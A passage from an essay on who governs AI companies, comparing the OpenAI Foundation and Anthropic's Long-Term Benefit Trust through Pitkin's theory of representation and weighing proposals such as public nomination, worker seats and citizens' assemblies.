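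The evidence of harm to investors is also mixed. The paper reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but Unilever had also published disappointing results and warned about rising costs. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but Unilever also tried and failed to buy GSK's consumer-health business in that period. OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 worried its investors, but by March 2026 the company was worth about ten times as much.

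Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey because the foundation and trust that control them mainly need money from the business. That is reasonable for Novo Nordisk but less so for Hershey. In 2002 a court stopped the Hershey trust from selling its stake at a premium, though it should have allowed the sale if money was all that mattered.

Excluding Hershey and Novo Nordisk leaves only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as examples of guardians whom investors could not remove. Even if only half of all such arrangements eventually broke down, two chosen at random would both break down a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the small number of cases and say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

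### How far the comparison goes

The older companies needed far less outside money than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Foundation-owned firms borrow little and grow slowly, so they seldom have to choose between keeping control and paying for the next project. Novo Nordisk could pay for its research from drug sales. OpenAI still depends on huge funding rounds, and Anthropic has promised to spend many years' revenue on computing. If investors lose confidence in either company's custodian body, they can do serious damage by refusing to invest more, however the charter allocates votes.

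It was also easier to judge whether the older companies were keeping to their missions. Ben & Jerry's had promised to oppose a growth hormone given to dairy cows, and anyone could find out whether its suppliers used it. Even so, the company's owner and directors disagreed about whether its mission, which its articles called "progressive" and "nonpartisan", covered sales in the West Bank. OpenAI's directors have to decide what benefits all of humanity. If they delay a model, they may prevent a disaster or let a more reckless competitor get ahead, and they might never find out which they had done.

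Mistakes at the older companies were also easier to correct. The Novo Nordisk Foundation waited until Novo Nordisk was in trouble before replacing its board, and the company can still recover. If a custodian waits for clear evidence that an AI system is dangerous, the harm may already have happened.

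## Whom these bodies represent

The members of both custodian bodies are supposed to act for humanity's benefit, although humanity did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished acting for people from being chosen by them and from answering to them, and the two bodies can claim little more than the first.

Authorisation gives a representative the right to act on someone's behalf. When a client signs a power of attorney, for example, what the lawyer then signs binds the client. Accountability comes afterwards, when representatives have to answer for what they did and may lose the job. Pitkin thought that neither was enough, because they describe how representation begins and ends but not what the representative should do in between. A senator who does nothing for a six-year term still has the voters'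 authority and still has to face them at the end.

Pitkin herself defined representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A responsive representative need not obey every instruction, but owes people a good reason for going against their wishes. She also required that the people represented be capable of judging and acting for themselves, so someone who looks after a baby does not represent it, even though they act in its interest.

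The companies claim only that their custodians act in humanity's interest. Anthropic says that its trustees are chosen for their expertise and are independent of management and investors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic complained that PBC status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The Trust makes most directors accountable to the trustees, but it does not make the trustees accountable to those stakeholders. OpenAI calls nearly all the Foundation's directors independent, but that label does not indicate who picked them. Neither body has to find out what people want or explain itself when it disagrees with them, so even excellent members would be closer to the baby's guardian than to Pitkin's representative.

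### How the two bodies compare

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects members | The existing directors | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who can remove them | Fellow directors, or a court at an attorney general's request | Fellow trustees, who can decline to re-elect them after a year |
| Who can sue | The attorneys general, or a fellow director | Under the 2023 design, Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing stockholders |
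| What the public can see | The charity's tax return, and an annual report on the mission that OpenAI Group owes | The trust agreement, because Anthropic filed it with its prospectus |
| Where members work | Ten of the eleven mainly in the United States, one in Latin America | All four for organisations based in the United States |
| Professions | Six heads of businesses, two AI researchers, a former foundation head, a lawyer, a retired general | Head of a health charity, head of a defence policy institute, economist, astrophysicist |

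The Foundation is more accountable than the Trust, mainly because it is a charity. Two elected officials can take its directors to court, and its tax return is public. The Trust has no duty to make public filings, according to loops. Its agreement became public only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares and investors had a right to know the rules.

Neither body has to publish its votes or its reasons. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when companies are "not required to make very much public". An attorney general can question the Foundation in private, but anyone else would need to find out what the safety committee had decided before they could hold it to account.

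Pitkin discussed another sense of the word, in which an assembly represents a people by resembling it. Neither body resembles the world's population. Of the 15 members, 14 work in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, though two of the Foundation's directors were born elsewhere, Adebayo Ogunlesi in Nigeria and David Vélez in Colombia. The members' careers are more alike than their origins. When OpenAI appointed Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, it praised their experience of "leading global organizations". No member holds a seat on behalf of a union, a patients' group or a foreign public.

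Pitkin did not think resemblance was enough either, because a perfect cross-section of humanity could still decide badly. But people from similar backgrounds are likely to overlook similar things, and neither body has a procedure for finding out what its members miss.

### The case for insulated trustees

A defender of the Trust might draw an argument from Ben Bernanke's previous job. From 2006 to 2014 he led the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose governors serve 14-year terms so that a president facing an election cannot easily make them cut interest rates. Voters want stable prices over the long run, but a politician gains from a boom this year. AI companies face a similar temptation, because customers and investors see the benefits of a new model at once, while the harm may come years later and fall on people who never used it. Trustees with no shares and no election to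 win are freer to consider that harm, as well as the interests of people not yet born, who cannot vote.

Expertise is another reason not to put such decisions to a popular vote. Judging whether a company can monitor its own models takes weeks of study, and an ordinary voter has little reason to do it because one vote almost never changes the result. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano had studied such questions for years before they joined the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. The argument is weaker for the Trust, which has not replaced Christiano with another AI safety researcher.

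Nobody has a practical way to hold a worldwide election for trustees. A vote among Americans would exclude about 96% of humanity. A vote among Claude's users would favour people who can afford it and leave out those who lose work because of it.

Critics can answer that the Federal Reserve has much of the public accountability that the trustees lack. Presidents nominated Bernanke twice, and the Senate confirmed him both times. While he was chairman, he had to report to Congress twice a year. Elected politicians designed the central bank's insulation from day-to-day politics and can remove it by changing the law. His task was also narrow enough for outsiders to judge, because the government publishes inflation and unemployment figures every month. The trustees chose him without a public hearing, for a one-year term, to pursue a goal that nobody knows how to measure.

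The best reply is that the Trust took no power from the public. Without it, investors would have elected the four directors whom the trustees now choose, and no senator would have questioned them. KSL described Anthropic as having insulated itself from investors to pursue "what it says is best for humanity". That wording captures both the attraction and the problem. But a company that answered only to investors would also have decided what was best for humanity, probably with less thought. This is a good defence of having trustees, but a much weaker defence of letting them choose one another.

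### The case against them

People who pick their own colleagues tend to pick people they already trust, and a body that does so for decades can lose the habit of disagreeing. Anthropic's trustees also consult the company, but no outside group, on each new trustee. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, Aprill said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A group that selects its own members would struggle to notice if most of them were somewhat swayed by that potential.

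Defenders of self-selection can point out that every other method has flaws too. A president could fill the seats with allies. An open election would favour whoever spent the most, and AI companies have a great deal to spend. Self-selection at least keeps investors and politicians from choosing members who will give them what they want.

The vagueness of the purpose is harder to defend. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, but has some probability *p* of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 50 million people. A year of further work would remove the danger. Releasing the model now is worse for humanity on average if

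*p* × 50,000,000 > 100,000,

which means if *p* is above 0.2%. A trustee who puts the probability at 0.1% should want to release the model, and one who puts it at 1% should want to wait. Both are sincerely serving humanity, and nobody can check either number. The sum also treats humanity as if it had a single interest. A patient who will die within the year without a new drug has good reason to accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse, and the words "benefit of humanity" do not tell a trustee which of them to favour.

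A narrower purpose might have been worse, though. Drafters in 2015 or 2021 could not have listed the decisions that would matter in 2026, and trustees bound to an outdated list might have had no power over the new ones. Other institutions manage with vague language. The American constitution forbids the government to take anyone's liberty without "due process of law", and judges have published their reasons for interpreting that phrase as they do for more than two centuries, so a lawyer can roughly predict how they will rule. The trustees and the Foundation's directors could build a similar record if they published their reasons, leaving out dangerous technical details.

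The law lets hardly anyone enforce either body's public purpose, so people harmed by a bad decision have no remedy beyond whatever ordinary injury law gives them. Anthropic has warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL. Many political theorists hold the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. Under that principle, a company whose AI might kill everyone should give everyone some say in its decisions.

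Taken seriously, the principle would give virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything, an awkward consequence that Robert Goodin accepted in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Giving 8 billion people a right to sue would similarly leave the companies unable to do anything, including make their models safer. Defenders of the trustees can reasonably say that protecting outsiders is a job for governments and regulators.

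Money is a partial substitute for a remedy. Kahn reports that Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund might directly support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. A translator in Manila who lost her clients to Claude might welcome a grant, but she would have no right to one and no one to appeal to if the fund turned her down.

### Others who claim to speak for the public

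Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware and can vote them out, which gives them an authority that the custodians lack. But the two states have about 40 million residents, roughly one in 200 of the people whom OpenAI's mission covers. The attorneys general's legal job is to protect charitable assets and the residents of their states, so a Kenyan with a complaint about ChatGPT is not really their constituent. Californians also choose an attorney general for many reasons, most of them unrelated to AI, and one who handled OpenAI badly but prosecuted fraud well might deserve to win again.

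EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that asked the securities regulator to examine OpenAI's planned listing, represents the public more loosely. Union members usually elect their leaders, so the unions in the coalition can claim some authorisation from them. Most of the charities and foundations have boards that choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's board does. Nobody can vote the coalition out if it misjudges what Californians want.

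A mandate matters less for a critic than for a custodian. EyesOnOpenAI cannot stop a model or dismiss a director. It has to persuade an official who can, and for that it needs good arguments more than a mandate. It would need a mandate if it asked for a seat on the Foundation's board, because other organisations that say they speak for the public could fairly ask why it should have one.

In April 2025, OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. OpenAI's board said the commission would gather views from "a wide range of stakeholders" on how the company's philanthropy could address long-term problems. The commission heard from community leaders and people who run local services, and reported in July. OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups.

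The commission made OpenAI more responsive about how it gives money away. OpenAI's board was entitled to ask for advice on charity. But in the month the commission began work, the signers of the open letter and the civic groups behind the petition were asking who should control OpenAI, a question the company had not put to the commission. Because OpenAI chose the commission's members and subject and could ignore its advice, the commission cannot count as the public's consent to the restructuring.

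Employees have more influence than any of these groups, as the events of November 2023 showed. An idea in Pitkin's book helps to judge whether they can use it on the public's behalf. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought that Birmingham, which elected no member of parliament, still had "virtual" representation because Bristol's members spoke for the trading interest the two cities shared. OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees share the public's interest in surviving a dangerous model, but their interests differ from the public's when it comes to the company's stock price and keeping jobs that AI could do. So they may represent the public quite well in a dispute about catastrophe but badly in one about the speed of automation.

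National governments have the strongest formal claim, at least where people elect them. They also have power over the companies without holding a seat on any board. 杨 reports in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构* that Anthropic temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models offline in June 2026 after a dispute with the Trump administration about cybersecurity. Several custodians, such as Nakasone and Bernanke, have worked in government, and the OpenAI Foundation presents Christiano's work for a federal AI testing centre under two administrations as a qualification. That experience may help them understand what officials want, but it does not authorise them to speak for a government, let alone its voters.

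Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon set a private mission against an elected government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The officials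 who made the demand worked for a president Americans had elected, while nobody at Anthropic had been elected. Yet the limit on surveillance would have protected Americans from their own government, and the limit on weapons would have protected foreigners who had no vote. An elected government can have authority from its people and still act against their interests, so Anthropic could have been right about the limits. It still had no public mandate to impose them, and a company with worse judgement could use the same freedom to refuse a good request.

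### Proposals to give the public a say

Under public nomination, a president or governor could nominate one or two trustees, perhaps with a legislature's approval, while the existing trustees chose the rest. The United States has tried something similar at Fannie Mae, a mortgage company with private shareholders and a public purpose, where the president could appoint five of the eighteen directors. George W. Bush stopped filling those seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008, when the government had to take control of the failing company. Five directors could never have outvoted the other thirteen, so the experience does not prove that public directors are useless, but it does show that a politician may not bother to appoint them. A president in a dispute with an AI company, as Trump was with Anthropic, might instead use an appointment to win it.

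Seats for affected groups have a longer record. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees management, though the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with worker directors invested at least as much as those without, contrary to opponents' fears, and paid about the same wages. They studied an older rule that reserved a third of the seats for workers. Germany dropped that rule in 1994 for new, smaller stock corporations, so the researchers could compare companies founded just before the change with those founded just after.

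A company knows who its workers are and can give each of them a ballot, but nobody has a list of the people whom AI affects. To give those people a seat, an official or director would have to decide whether it went to nurses, illustrators or Indian programmers, and would gain much of the influence that the seat was supposed to give away. Through its Class E stock, Anthropic gives a vote to its own employees, the one affected group that is easy to count.

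A citizens' assembly avoids that choice by picking members by lottery. It pays them to attend, gives them time to question experts, and asks for recommendations. A worldwide lottery for 100 seats would pick about 18 people from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States, which is very different from the membership of either custodian body. In 2021 a project called the Global Assembly used a lottery to recruit about 100 people from around the world. They deliberated online about climate change, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at that year's United Nations summit. The governments there had no duty to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect.

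*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller experiment by Anthropic, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's suggestions. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's.

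The experiment showed that members of the public can write sensible rules for an AI system, and that following those rules need not make it less capable. It did not test whether they could govern the system's developer, because no participant chose a trustee, saw a safety report or delayed a release. All the participants were American, and Anthropic decided what to ask, how to turn the votes into principles and what to do with the result.

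An assembly's influence seems to depend on what the people in power must do with its advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. An AI company could do the same just as easily, and with less embarrassment, because its leaders do not need the members' votes.

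An assembly would also be too slow to decide whether staff should restart a test over a weekend. It could be more useful answering questions in advance, such as how much extra risk would justify an earlier medical breakthrough, or which uses of a model the company should refuse even if a government demands them. The custodians would then have to follow its recommendations or publish their reasons for rejecting them. That would make them close to responsive in Pitkin's sense, while leaving them the final decision.

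The Trust, which had an empty trustee seat to fill in October 2026, could try this without a new law. Its trustees already consult Anthropic before they elect a fellow trustee, and the published account of the Trust's design does not forbid them from consulting others.
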